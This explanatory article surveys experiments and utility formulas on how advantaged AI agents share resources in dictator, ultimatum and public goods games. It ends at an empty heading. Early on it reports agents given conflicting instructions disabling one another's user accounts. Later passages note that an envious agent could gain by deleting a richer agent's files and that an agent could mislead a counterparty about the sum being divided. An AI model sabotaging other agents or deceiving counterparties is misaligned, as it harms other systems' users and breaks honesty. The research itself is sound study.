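# Fairness and self-restraint by advantaged AI agents

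## Advantage, fairness and self-restraint: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a program that makes decisions and carries them out with little human involvement at each step. These agents negotiate prices, divide resources and work on shared computer systems. Often one of them, called the advantaged agent, can secure more than the others can, for itself or for the person it represents. Research on advantaged agents borrows many of its methods from experimental economics, where researchers have studied people in the same position for decades. The main questions are how much of its advantage an agent uses, what leads it to use less, and when using less is a mistake.

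In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) told eight language models to assume they had $10 and to decide how to split it with another participant, who had no say. Each model could have kept all of it, but most gave away half. The researchers used ten neutral wordings of the request and repeated each one ten times, because small changes of phrasing can shift a model's answer. The models from Anthropic and DeepSeek stayed close to an even split. Those from xAI, Google and Meta often gave away more than half, and only a small Qwen model kept more than half with any frequency. No real money changed hands, and newer models have since replaced all eight.

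Those models had an advantage because they had the right to decide. Negotiating skill can also give an agent an advantage. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace in which Claude models bought and sold employees' belongings for them, a broken folding bike sold for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented the owner and for $65 when the larger Claude Opus 4.5 did, with the same buyer. Information can give an advantage too, since a negotiator who alone knows that there is $100 to divide can offer $20 and let the other side believe that this is half of $40. An agent may also have more resources or be more productive, for example if it gets three times as much output as another from every hour of computing time. Finally, an agent may control a system that others need. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same backend (the server side of a piece of software), each in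 a different programming language, and they began to disable one another's user accounts, according to a passage from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Discovers AI Agents Given Conflicting Instructions Soon Tried to Sabotage Each Other*.

### Three games

Most of the experiments use a few simple games. In the dictator game, which the eight models played, one player (the dictator) receives a sum and decides how much of it to give to a recipient, who must accept. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing, because the recipient cannot punish or repay them.

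The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer suggests a split, and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Working backward from the responder's choice gives the selfish solution. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, because refusing yields nothing. A selfish proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules permit, such as one dollar out of ten.

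In the public goods game nobody proposes anything. Each of *n* players holds an endowment *e* and pays some part of it, *c*, into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor *m*, larger than 1 but smaller than *n*, and shares the result equally among all the players, whatever each of them paid in. A player therefore ends with

*e* − *c* + *m* × (sum of all contributions) / *n*.

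If four players have 10 points each and the factor is 2, every point a player contributes returns half a point to that player. A purely selfish player therefore contributes nothing, whatever the others do. If all four reason this way, each ends with 10 points. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 20. A lone free-rider among three full contributors ends with 25 points, while the contributors end with 15 each. Economists call this a social dilemma, because each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does so. Anyone who can draw on a pot that others fill has the same kind of advantage as the free-rider.

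### How people play

People depart from the selfish prediction in both of the games about dividing a sum. *Sharing Losses in Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Cochard and Flage, 2023) gives the usual baselines, which come from meta-analyses (statistical summaries of many experiments). In the dictator game, 64% of dictators gave something, and the average gift was 28.3% of the sum (Engel, 2011, *Dictator games*). In the ultimatum game, proposers offered 40% on average and responders refused 16% of offers, according to Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen, who pooled 75 results from 37 papers.

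The gap between 28% and 40% is informative, but the two figures come from different collections of experiments. The meta-analysis *Social preferences across different populations* covers both games under the same criteria (anonymous players, real money, no earlier game). It estimates 30.6% for the dictator game, from 144 results, and 42.58% for the ultimatum game, from 96. So people give even when nothing forces them to, and they give about twelve percentage points more when the other player can refuse. The paper uses the term "strategic gift" for the extra amount a proposer offers to avoid a refusal.

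Results vary widely around these averages, with mean gifts in individual dictator experiments ranging from 6.3% to 47%. In the same meta-analysis, the predicted gap between the games was about 6 points at the lowest level of economic development in the sample and nearly 18 at the highest, mostly because dictators in richer countries gave less. Results also depend on the set-up. Cochard and Flage found that dictators leave the recipient somewhat more when the two must share a loss than when they share a gain. A re-analysis by Zhang and Ortmann, which FORRT's *Dictator games* lists in an atlas of replications, confirmed Engel's findings except that it showed a significant effect of letting dictators take money from the recipient as well as give it, where Engel had reported none. Many advantaged agents outside the laboratory can also do both. Anyone claiming that a model is "more generous than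 humans" therefore needs to specify which humans and which version of the game.

### Self-restraint and its look-alikes

An agent shows self-restraint when it takes less than it could get and neither inability nor fear of a penalty explains why. This definition concerns behaviour and its causes, and leaves open whether the agent has anything like a conscience. It is harder to apply than it looks, because an agent may hand over half of a sum for other reasons.

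Fear of refusal is the most familiar selfish reason for restraint. Suppose a proposer with 100 points believes that responders accept an offer of 20 half of the time and an offer of 40 in 95 cases out of 100. The low offer earns the proposer 0.5 × 80 = 40 points on average, and the high one 0.95 × 60 = 57. A perfectly selfish proposer therefore offers 40, which is what people offer. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) tested ten language models on both games. In the dictator game, where the receiver cannot refuse, DeepSeek-R1 gave away almost nothing. In the ultimatum game its most common offer was a single rupee, but it often offered more, and in the reasoning it writes out before answering, it openly considered how little it could offer without risking a rejection. Fear of retaliation works in the same way.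 An agent that leaves a rival's files alone because the rival could delete its own is only being careful.

An agent may also take less now because it expects to get more later. A seller may give a returning customer a good price to secure future sales, and still take as much as the customer will bear over the whole relationship. *Social preferences across different populations* leaves out ultimatum experiments in which players met the same partner repeatedly, because those players could gain from a good reputation.

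A model may also give because it misunderstands the game. If it doesn't realize that it could keep everything, its gift is not evidence of restraint. A selfish player who understands the rules should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game as in the dictator game, since only in the ultimatum game can the recipient refuse. Of the ten models that Polachek and colleagues tested, five offered more when the recipient could refuse. The other five offered more when the recipient could not, and the researchers conclude that these models failed to tell the two games apart. They may be right, but the models could have had another reason to give more. Cochard and Flage cite work by Handgraaf and colleagues suggesting that a recipient's powerlessness can lead people to give, and a model could have picked up that habit from human writing. A model that always splits equally would offer the same amount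 in both games even if it understood them.

Obedience can also be mistaken for self-restraint. Einwiller and colleagues replaced a one-line system prompt (the standing instructions a developer places ahead of the user's request) with the longer ones companies had written for their commercial assistants. DeepSeek's prompt made several models much more generous, while Claude's had little effect. An explicit order to be fair is a more direct form of the same influence. If a model splits evenly because its prompt demands it, the restraint comes from whoever wrote the prompt and may disappear when someone edits the text. The distinction is less clear with post-training, which turns a raw language model into an assistant, because developers can instil a habit of sharing at that stage. An agent that shares out of such a habit, without being instructed to or expecting a penalty if it doesn't, does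 meet the definition of self-restraint.

Any of these explanations could account for a single even split. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the situation, for instance by removing the veto or the prospect of another round, and see whether the generosity continues.

### Playing for points and acting for a principal

The word "selfish" fits some agents better than others. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, which is usually the points in its game. When it passes up points, it gives up what it was trained to collect. A language model gains nothing by keeping ten imaginary dollars, and Einwiller and colleagues list a lack of self-interest or goals among the possible explanations for the even splits they saw. If an agent gives up nothing by being generous, its generosity is weak evidence of how it would act with something at stake.

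Many agents also act for a principal, the person or organisation they represent, and deal with a counterparty, the other side in the negotiation. The principal then bears the loss from any concession the agent makes. In *Project Deal*, Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and their agents then closed deals without coming back for approval. One employee, who would be dealing with colleagues, wanted to come across as nice and "not a haggler". Another told the agent to negotiate hard and lowball at first. An agent that gives way easily would please the counterparty equally in both cases, but it would serve only the first employee's wishes.

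Restraint is therefore morally different for an agent that shares on its own initiative, because it may be giving away another person's money, whereas the dictator in a dictator game gives away his own. Restraint can also harm people outside the deal. For example, two selling agents that decline to undercut each other are being considerate at the expense of every buyer.

### What counts as fair

Judging whether an agent took more than its fair share requires a standard of fairness, and the common standards disagree when agents differ in what they can do with a resource. Suppose agents A and B divide 100 units of a resource, such as hours of computing time. A earns 3 points per unit and B earns 1. If A gets *u* units, A earns 3*u* points and B earns 100 − *u*.

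Someone who wants the largest total adds the two payoffs and gets 100 + 2*u*. This sum grows with every unit that goes to A, so they would give A all 100. Someone who wants the largest product of the two payoffs, a standard from the mathematician John Nash's work on bargaining, maximizes 3*u* × (100 − *u*) and would give A 50 units. Someone who wants equal payoffs sets 3*u* equal to 100 − *u* and would give A 25 units.

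| Standard | Units (A, B) | Points (A, B) | Total points | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100, 0 | 300, 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Largest product | 50, 50 | 150, 50 | 200 | 7,500 |
| Equal payoffs | 25, 75 | 75, 75 | 150 | 5,625 |

Maximizing the total wastes nothing but leaves B with no points. Equalizing payoffs leaves B as well off as A but halves the total the two could have produced, because each unit moved from A to B loses three points and gains one. (Economists also have formulas in which an agent dislikes inequality by degrees, with a guilt weight for being ahead.) Maximizing the product of the payoffs never leaves either side with nothing when both could have something, because the product would then be zero. The result also does not depend on the scale on which each agent counts its points. If A earned 30 points per unit instead of 3, maximizing the product would still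 split the units evenly, while equalizing payoffs would leave A with only about 3 units.

If A is the dictator and keeps 50 of the 100 units, the split looks fair to an observer who counts units, but A ends up with three times as many points as B. If A keeps everything, it does what a purely selfish agent would do, but also what an agent trying to maximize the total points would do, so an observer couldn't tell the two apart from this choice alone. If B is the dictator, it could keep 75 units, which looks selfish but would leave both with equal points.

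The conflict between the standards also depends on whether the agents can pass points to each other afterwards. If they can, A could take all 100 units, earn 300 points and give B half. Each would then have 150 points, which leaves neither worse off than under the even split of units and both better off than with 75 points each. Many real resources do not allow such transfers, and in those cases the conflict remains.

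Another way to judge fairness is by local norms, which requires no calculation. *Social preferences across different populations* describes an offer as fair if it meets the norm where it is made, so giving 30% looks greedy where recipients expect half and generous where they expect a tenth. This standard suits experiments in a single village or university, but an AI agent that deals with people in many countries has no single local norm to meet.

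## Payoff formulas that make an agent give up part of its advantage

An agent that maximizes only its own payoff keeps whatever it can get. To make it give up some of that, a designer has to change what it maximizes, usually by adding the other side's payoff to the formula. Economists wrote most of these formulas to explain how people play laboratory games, and computer scientists later used several of them as training rewards for software agents.

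In 1999 the economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed a simple one. For two players it reads

*U* = *x* − α × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β × max(*x* − *y*, 0),

where *U* is the agent's utility, *x* its own payoff and *y* the other player's. Each "max" equals the gap if the gap is positive and zero otherwise, so at most one of the two penalties applies. An agent that is behind loses α for every unit of the gap, and an agent that is ahead loses β. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, compare the two penalties to envy and guilt, hence the names envy weight for α and guilt weight for β. If an agent with β = 0.4 has 70 points and the other player has 30, the outcome is worth 70 − 0.4 × 40 = 54 to it.

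With *N* players, the agent compares itself with each of the others in turn:

*U* = *x* − α/(*N* − 1) × (sum of all gaps to players above it) − β/(*N* − 1) × (sum of all gaps to players below it).

Dividing by *N* − 1 keeps the penalties from growing just because the group is larger. Inequality among the other players doesn't enter the formula. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least 0 but below 1. They also assume that α is at least as large as β, because people seem to mind being behind more than being ahead. They concede that some people enjoy being ahead, which would make β negative, but find that this would hardly change the results of the games they study.

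### When an agent that is ahead gives something away

Suppose an agent is ahead of one other player and considers handing over one unit. This would lower its own payoff by one and raise the other player's by one, so the gap would shrink by two. The agent values that reduction at 2β, which outweighs the unit it loses if β is above 1/2.

The threshold changes if a gift gains or loses value in the transfer. If the receiver gets *m* units for each unit given, each unit given narrows the gap by 1 + *m*, and the agent gives if its guilt weight β is above 1/(1 + *m*). If an hour of computing time is worth three times as much to the receiver as to the agent, β must be above 1/4. If half of every gift is lost, β must be above 2/3. The agent stops giving once the two are level, since any further gift would put it behind.

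An agent needs a larger guilt weight, β, to give in a larger group. Suppose the agent is ahead of all *N* − 1 others and gives one unit to one of them. The gap to the receiver closes by 2 and the gap to each of the other *N* − 2 players closes by 1, for a total of *N*. The formula multiplies this total by β/(*N* − 1), so the agent gives if β is above (*N* − 1)/*N*, which is 2/3 in a group of three and 0.9 in a group of ten. The threshold is the same if the agent divides the unit among all the others, because the gaps still close by a total of *N*.

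An agent needs a smaller guilt weight, β, to contribute to a common pot than to give points directly to another player. In the four-player public goods game from the previous section, a lone free-rider ends with 25 points and the three contributors with 15 each. The free-rider values this outcome at 25 − 10β. If it also contributes everything, all four end with 20, so it prefers to contribute if β is above 1/2. It would give a point directly to one of the other three only if β were above 3/4. But envy can undo the cooperation, because the other players would rather contribute nothing than fall behind a free-rider. Fehr and Schmidt show that in this game a single player with a guilt weight below 1/2 is enough to make zero contributions the only equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone).

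A dictator dividing 100 points switches abruptly from keeping everything to giving half as β passes 0.5. Keeping everything leaves a gap of 100 and gives a utility of 100 − 100β, while an even split leaves no gap and gives a utility of 50. With β = 0.4 the dictator keeps everything, because 60 is more than 50. With β = 0.6 it gives half, because keeping everything gives only 40. It never prefers a split in between, because each point it gives away, up to the 50th, changes its utility by the same amount.

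Under the formula, only a dictator with β at exactly 1/2 would be content to give an amount between nothing and half, but many people give such amounts. Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Forsythe and colleagues in which about 20% of dictators gave nothing, about 20% gave half and 60% gave something in between. In another, by Andreoni and Miller, about 40% gave nothing and about 40% gave half, which fits the formula better but still leaves a fifth of the dictators unexplained.

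Fehr and Schmidt's remedy is to let the penalty for being ahead grow faster than the gap. Suppose the penalty is the square of the gap divided by 200. Keeping all 100 points is then worth 100 − 50 = 50, giving 25 is worth 75 − 12.5 = 62.5, and giving half is worth 50. The best gift is 25, because each further point given would reduce the penalty by less than one point. This formula fits human giving better, but it makes the mathematics harder, and the share given now depends on the size of the sum. The same dictator leaves a gap of 50 points whenever it can, so it would give 475 out of 1,000 and nothing out of 40.

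### Offers to an envious responder

Envy matters more when the other side can refuse. Suppose a proposer offers a responder a share *s* of the sum, less than half. The responder would be behind by 1 − 2*s*, so accepting is worth *s* − α(1 − 2*s*). Refusing leaves both players with nothing and is worth zero. The lowest share the responder accepts is therefore

*s* = α/(1 + 2α).

With α = 0.5, this is 1/4, or 25 points out of 100, because the gap is then 50 points and 25 − 0.5 × 50 = 0. With α = 1 it is about 33 points, and with α = 4 it is about 44. It stays below 50 points however large α is.

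A proposer with no guilt will therefore offer 25 points if it knows that the responder's envy weight is 0.5. Fehr and Schmidt assume, from past experiments, that 30% of responders have an envy weight of 0, 30% of 0.5, 30% of 1 and 10% of 4. In that case, 60% of responders accept an offer of 25, which earns the proposer 45 points on average. An offer of a third is accepted by 90% and earns 60 on average. All responders accept an offer of 44, but it earns only about 56. So even a selfish proposer offers a third of the sum if it doesn't know the responder's envy weight. A proposer with a guilt weight of 0.25 does best to offer 44, although it would give nothing in a dictator game.

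When responders compete, the proposer no longer has to fear refusal. Fehr and Schmidt discuss an experiment by Güth, Marchand and Rullière in which one proposer faced several responders and needed only one of them to accept. By the fifth and last round, the average offer had dropped to 15% of the sum, and 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. It was a single small study, but the formula accounts for the result, because an envious responder gets no closer to equality by refusing if somebody else accepts. Only the proposer's own guilt can then keep the offer up, and its weight would have to be above (*N* − 1)/*N*.

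### Other formulas

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, give the agent a direct weight on the other player's payoff, with one value for when it is ahead and another for when it is behind:

*U* = (1 − ρ) × *x* + ρ × *y* if the agent is ahead,

*U* = (1 − σ) × *x* + σ × *y* if it is behind.

The first line equals *x* − ρ(*x* − *y*), so ρ is the guilt weight. A dictator with ρ = 0.4 keeps all 100 points, and one with ρ = 0.6 gives away 50. A negative σ works like the envy weight. Charness and Rabin, however, propose that σ is usually positive but smaller than ρ, so an agent welcomes the other's gains even when it is behind, but less than when it is ahead.

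In one of their tests, which separates the two views well, participants chose between 400 each and a split of 375 for themselves and 750 for the other person. Nobody with the envy weight Fehr and Schmidt assume would pay 25 to fall behind, but anyone with a σ above 1/15 would. Fehr and Schmidt (2006) report in *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism* that 49% took the unequal split. But when a questionnaire offered a larger gap, 62% preferred 400 each to 400 for themselves and 2,000 for the other person, although the unequal split would have cost them nothing. So neither a positive nor a negative σ fits everybody.

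Charness and Rabin also lower both weights by a fixed amount when the other player has behaved badly. If that amount is 0.2, a dictator's ρ falls from 0.6 to 0.4, and the dictator gives a selfish partner nothing instead of half.

Psychologists express the weights as an angle, which they call social value orientation. In its simplest form, the utility is cos θ × *x* + sin θ × *y*. An agent at 0 degrees cares only about itself, one at 45 degrees cares equally about both, and one at 90 degrees cares only about the other. Unlike the Fehr–Schmidt formula, this one does not compare the payoffs, so it gives the agent no reason to stop at an even split. A dictator keeps all 100 points if its angle is below 45 degrees and gives them all away if it is above.

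The angle can also serve as a target. The actual division has an angle whose tangent is *y*/*x*, and the agent loses points for each degree between that angle and its target. Suppose the target is 30 degrees and each degree of difference subtracts 2 points. Keeping everything (0 degrees) is worth 100 − 60 = 40, and an even split (45 degrees) is worth 50 − 30 = 20. The dictator does best by giving about 37 points, which hits the target and leaves it with 63.

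In guilt aversion, the agent's loss depends on what the other person expected, not on how far the agent is ahead. Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues (2020), in *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, use a version that they take from Battigalli and Dufwenberg:

*U* = *x* − *g* × max(*E* − *y*, 0),

where *E* is the payoff that the agent believes the other expects and *g* is its sensitivity to letting the other down. If the dictator believes that the recipient expects 30 points and *g* is 1.5, keeping everything is worth 100 − 45 = 55 and giving 30 is worth 70. It gives exactly 30. With *g* below 1 it gives nothing.

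Promises matter under this formula because they raise expectations. In trust games by Charness and Dufwenberg, which Fehr and Schmidt describe in their survey, players who had promised to return a favour were more likely to do so. But an agent can lower its guilt by lowering expectations. If only the agent knows that the sum is 100 points, it can let the other side believe that 20 points is half, and then keep 80 without any penalty.

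Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, start from proportional fairness, a standard that engineers first used to share capacity in telecommunication networks. It maximizes the sum of the logarithms of the payoffs, which is Nash's product standard in another form. To turn it into the utility of a single agent, they give the others' logarithms a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

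*U* = log *x* + *w* × log *y*.

A dictator with this utility gives the fraction *w*/(1 + *w*) of the sum. From a 100-point sum, that is 50 points if *w* is 1, about 33 if it is 0.5 and 20 if it is 0.25. The formula can produce gifts of every size up to half without an added curve. The logarithm of a payoff falls without limit as the payoff approaches zero, so a dictator with any positive *w* gives something. The formula fails when a payoff is zero or negative, because the logarithm is undefined there.

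Xu and colleagues also work out when cooperation is stable in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does. Suppose both earn 3 if they cooperate, while a lone defector earns 4 and leaves the other with 1. Neither player gains by defecting on a cooperator if *w* is at least log(4/3)/log(3/1), about 0.26. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, defecting is worth 4 − 3β and cooperating is worth 3, so the guilt weight β has to be at least 1/3.

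The formulas differ most when a gift is worth more to the receiver than to the giver. The table shows how many of 100 points a dictator gives away, first when the receiver gets one point for each point given and then when the receiver gets three.

| Utility | Given at 1 to 1 | Given at 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt weight β = 0.4 | 0 | 25 |
| Guilt weight β = 0.6 | 50 | 25 |
| Squared gap, divided by 200 | 25 | 19 |
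| ρ = 0.6 ahead, σ = 0.3 behind | 50 | 100 |
| Angle of 30 degrees as weights | 0 | 100 |
| Target angle of 30 degrees | 37 | 16 |
| Guilt aversion, 30 points expected | 30 | 10 |
| Logarithms, *w* = 0.5 | 33 | 33 |

When gifts are tripled, an agent that wants a certain balance between the payoffs may give less, because a smaller gift achieves that balance, whereas an agent that puts a fixed weight on the other's payoff may give everything. Fehr and Schmidt report that Andreoni and Vesterlund, using dictator games with varying exchange rates, classed 44% of their 141 participants as selfish, 35% as equalizers and 21% as people who maximize the total. A developer who chooses one payoff formula for an agent is choosing which of these types it will resemble.

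### Levelling down

An agent that dislikes gaps can close one without making anybody better off, by destroying what the richer side has. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is the basis of a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, an agent that is ahead has no reason to do it. Destroying one unit of its own payoff narrows the gap by one unit, but the agent values that at only β, which is less than the unit it lost because β is below 1. Fehr and Schmidt set that limit because they found it very implausible that anyone would throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead.

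The envy weight has no such limit. Suppose an agent that is behind can give up one unit of its own payoff to destroy *k* units of the other agent's. The gap closes by *k* − 1, so the agent does it if *k* is above (1 + α)/α. With α = 4, it will pay a dollar to destroy more than $1.25 of the other's money, and with α = 0.5, it must destroy more than $3. If the destruction is free, any positive envy weight is enough, so an agent with this utility and access to a richer agent's files would gain by deleting them.

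Researchers disagree about how many people behave this way. Refusals in ultimatum games may be levelling down, with the responder destroying the whole sum to avoid being behind, or they may be retaliation. Charness and Rabin point out that the only way to hit back at a greedy proposer in these games also reduces inequality. In their experiments, with 467 participants and 29 games, few people paid to lower someone's payoff just to reduce inequality, and only a minority did so when it was free. These results suggest that retaliation explains many of the refusals. However, Fehr and Schmidt cite an experiment by Andreoni and Miller in which 23% of participants reduced the payoff of an opponent who was better off. Charness and Rabin don't claim to have disproved the inequality-based theories.

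A developer can depart from human preferences here by giving an agent a positive guilt weight and an envy weight of zero. Such an agent shares when it is ahead and never levels down. But it also accepts any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer who knows this can take nearly everything.

A guilt weight can be wasteful even without envy. Suppose β is 0.8 and 70% of every gift is lost on the way. Giving raises the dictator's utility if β is above 1/(1 + 0.3), about 0.77, so the dictator gives until the two are level. By then it has given up about 77 of its 100 points and each side holds about 23, so more than half of the original sum is lost. This isn't levelling down, because the recipient has 23 points instead of none, but few principals would want an agent to do it.

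### Whom the agent compares itself with, and since when

All the results for groups depend on who is in the group. An agent that compares itself only with the recipient gives if β is above 0.5. If it also compares itself with eight bystanders who are as poor as the recipient, it gives only if β is above 0.9.

A single richer bystander has a stronger effect. Suppose three agents hold 100, 80 and 0 points, and the one with 80 considers giving a point to the one with nothing. The gap below it would close by 2, which raises its utility by β after the division by two. The gap above it would widen by 1, which lowers its utility by α/2. Including the point given away, its utility would change by −1 + β − α/2, which is negative for every β below 1. In a group of any size, as long as one other agent is richer, no permitted guilt weight makes an agent give points away one for one, even if it is far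 ahead of everyone else.

Bolton and Ockenfels's rival theory, which Fehr and Schmidt review, avoids these comparisons by letting the agent care only about its own share of the total. Charness and Rabin tested this by letting a participant choose between 575 for each of three people and a split that gave the participant 600 and the other two 900 and 300. The participant's share is a third either way, so someone who cares only about that share and about money takes the 600. But 54% chose the equal split, so many people evidently do consider how individual others are doing.

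That concern doesn't always protect a powerless third party. Güth and van Damme had a proposer divide a sum among itself, a responder who could refuse and a third player who could do nothing. Proposers gave the responder a substantial share and the third player little or nothing, and no responder clearly refused on the third player's behalf. Fehr and Schmidt show that their formula can produce this result. A responder who gets as much as the proposer loses more by refusing than by being ahead of the third player, and the proposer gives the third player nothing unless its guilt weight is above 2/3. Two agents can therefore treat each other fairly while leaving out everyone who cannot block the deal. In the same survey, Fehr and Schmidt call the choice of comparison group "clearly an important unsolved problem".

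A similar difficulty is whether to count past wealth. A dictator with β = 0.6 gives away 50 of its 100 points if only those points count. If the recipient already owns 200 points and the comparison includes them, the dictator starts out behind and keeps everything. If instead the dictator owns 200 points and the recipient has none, the dictator gives away all 100 and is still ahead. Equal savings don't change the dictator's choice under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, because they cancel out of the difference between the players, but they do change it under a formula that uses logarithms. With logarithms, a dictator with *w* = 0.5 gives 33 points when neither player owns anything and none when both already own 100.

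Benjamin, another economist covered in the survey, models fairness by measuring changes from what each side had before and counting a person's own losses more heavily than gains. He uses this to explain why people often think it's unfair to raise a sitting tenant's rent but don't object to charging a new tenant more. The increase leaves the sitting tenant worse off than before, while the new tenant and the landlord both gain from their deal.

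When payoffs arrive over time, the designer also has to decide how far back to compare them. Hughes and colleagues, who trained reinforcement-learning agents on the *N*-player formula, gave each agent a running record of everyone's rewards in which older rewards gradually count for less. An agent that took a large share long ago is therefore eventually treated as equal to the others, even if it still holds everything it took.

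## How self-restraint is measured

A payoff formula predicts what an agent with known weights will do. Researchers who test an agent see its choices and have to work out what produced them. They need to score the outcome, then vary the game to separate self-restraint from caution, habit and misunderstanding.

### Scoring an outcome

The simplest measure is the share a dictator gives away, which is 20% if the dictator keeps 80 of 100 points and gives away 20. For groups, economists often use the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality. It is the sum of the payoff gaps between all pairs of players, divided by the number of players times their total payoff. For the 80/20 split, that is 60/(2 × 100) = 0.3. Subtracting the coefficient from one gives a score that rises with equality, in this case 0.7.

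Jain's index, which comes from computer networking, divides the square of the total payoff by the number of players times the sum of the squared payoffs. An 80/20 split between two players scores 100²/(2 × (80² + 20²)), or about 0.74. Nash's standard is the product of the payoffs. For the same split, it is 80 × 20 = 1,600, which is 64% of the 2,500 from an even split.

| Payoffs (dictator, recipient) | Share given | One minus Gini | Jain's index | Product relative to 50/50 | Surplus lost |
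|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100, 0 | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 80, 20 | 20% | 0.7 | 0.74 | 64% | 0% |
| 50, 50 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 20, 80 | 80% | 0.7 | 0.74 | 64% | 0% |
| 20, 20 | 20% | 1 | 1 | 16% | 60% |

Only the share given distinguishes a dictator who keeps 80 points from one who gives 80 away. With two players, one minus Gini cannot fall below 0.5, so a score of 0.7 is worse than it seems. With ten players it can fall to 0.1, so scores from groups of different sizes cannot be compared directly.

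In the last row, somebody has destroyed 60 of the dictator's 80 points, yet Gini and Jain's index both still give a perfect score. A measure of equality should therefore be paired with a measure of waste. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) uses an efficiency ratio, which is the total value the agents achieved divided by the largest total they could have achieved. One minus this ratio is the share of the surplus lost. For agents A and B from the first section, who earn 3 points and 1 point per unit, equalizing payoffs loses half the surplus.

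Researchers should score each run before averaging the scores. An agent that keeps everything in half of its runs and gives everything away in the other half gives away 50% on average, the same as an agent that always splits evenly. But its Jain's index averages 0.5, compared with 1 for the agent that splits evenly.

Agents often divide things that they value differently. An allocation is then proportional if every agent gets at least an equal fraction of the total by its own valuation, and envy-free if no agent prefers another's bundle. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the role of one of four pirates dividing a treasure. In one example, the pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together. This share meets the proportional standard, since a quarter of the treasure is $59, but the pirate envies nobody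 only if it values no other pirate's bundle at more than $73.

With a common pool, restraint has to be scored against what a selfish agent would take, which may be less than the maximum. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) uses a pool in which crowding lowers the return on effort. To illustrate, suppose an agent with 10 units of effort puts *x* of them into the pool and earns 10 − *x* + *x* × (3 − 0.1 × total effort). If the other agent puts in 5 units, putting in 7 or 8 earns 15.6 points and putting in all 10 earns only 15. An agent that puts in 7 is earning as much as it can, so only smaller amounts are evidence of restraint.

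### Comparing dictator gifts with ultimatum offers

None of these scores shows why an agent gave 20 points. Researchers isolate the effect of refusal risk by having the same agent play both the dictator game and the ultimatum game. If it gives 30 points on average as a dictator and offers 45 as a proposer, refusal risk accounts for about 15 points of the offer, and the other 30 need a different explanation.

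The instructions for the two games have to match closely, or a difference in results may come from the wording. Polachek and colleagues took the instructions of a human ultimatum experiment and changed as little as possible for the dictator game. They kept the label "proposer" and called the other player a receiver instead of a responder. They queried each model 150 times for every combination of game, stake and starting wealth.

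The 15 points are what the veto adds to the gift the agent would have made anyway. They can understate the fear of refusal. An agent that would offer 45 out of fear alone and 30 out of guilt alone offers 45, not 75, because 45 already satisfies both motives.

An ultimatum offer also depends on what the proposer expects the responder to refuse. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) estimates a guilt weight of 0.542 for Google's Gemma model from the ultimatum game. However, a proposer without any guilt can make generous offers if it expects low ones to be refused, so the estimate is reliable only if its assumption about those expectations is correct. Researchers can avoid having to make this assumption by telling the proposer how the responder decides. In games run by Abels and colleagues, the prompt similarly discloses the rule that a scripted partner follows.

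### Varying the price of giving

A price-of-giving menu is a series of dictator games that vary how much the receiver gets for each unit the dictator gives up. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, an agent gives at one for one only if its guilt weight β is above 1/2, but if the gift doubles, β only has to be above 1/3. An agent that gives when the gift doubles, but not at one for one, therefore has a β between 1/3 and 1/2.

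Varying how much the recipient gets for each token given narrows the range for β further. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) uses prompts in which each of 100 tokens becomes either two tokens or half a token for the recipient, and *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) uses multipliers of 4 and 0.25. With the ordinary dictator game, where the multiplier is 1, these five multipliers would place an agent's β between neighbouring thresholds at 1/5, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5.

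The amount by which gifts are multiplied also matters. If the recipient gets two points for each point given, an agent that wants equal payoffs gives about 33 of its 100 points, while an agent that wants the largest total gives all 100. If the recipient gets only one point for each point given, an even split would be consistent with either aim, because no gift changes the total. Motives can be hard to tell apart even with several choices. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) found that a dislike of being ahead can produce the same kind of choices as strong altruism, and suggests that guilt may be a willingness to raise others to one's own level but no further.

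Some answers fit no guilt weight. An agent that gives when the recipient gets one unit for each unit given up, but gives nothing when the recipient would get two, either has made a mistake or is following some other rule. Abels and colleagues estimate mistakes and preferences together. Their model gives each available choice a probability that rises with its utility, and has extra parameters for short-sighted planning, repeating the previous choice and random lapses. They then look for the combinations of preferences and errors that make the observed choices most likely. A small contribution to a common pot, for example, may come from indifference to others or from a failure to think about later rounds.

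Three recent models gave their own and their partner's payoff about equal weight in one-off allocation tasks. In games where the partner also made decisions, the same models gave the partner's payoff almost no weight. This difference is a reason not to rely on allocation tasks alone to measure self-restraint.

### Changing the role, the stakes and the recipient

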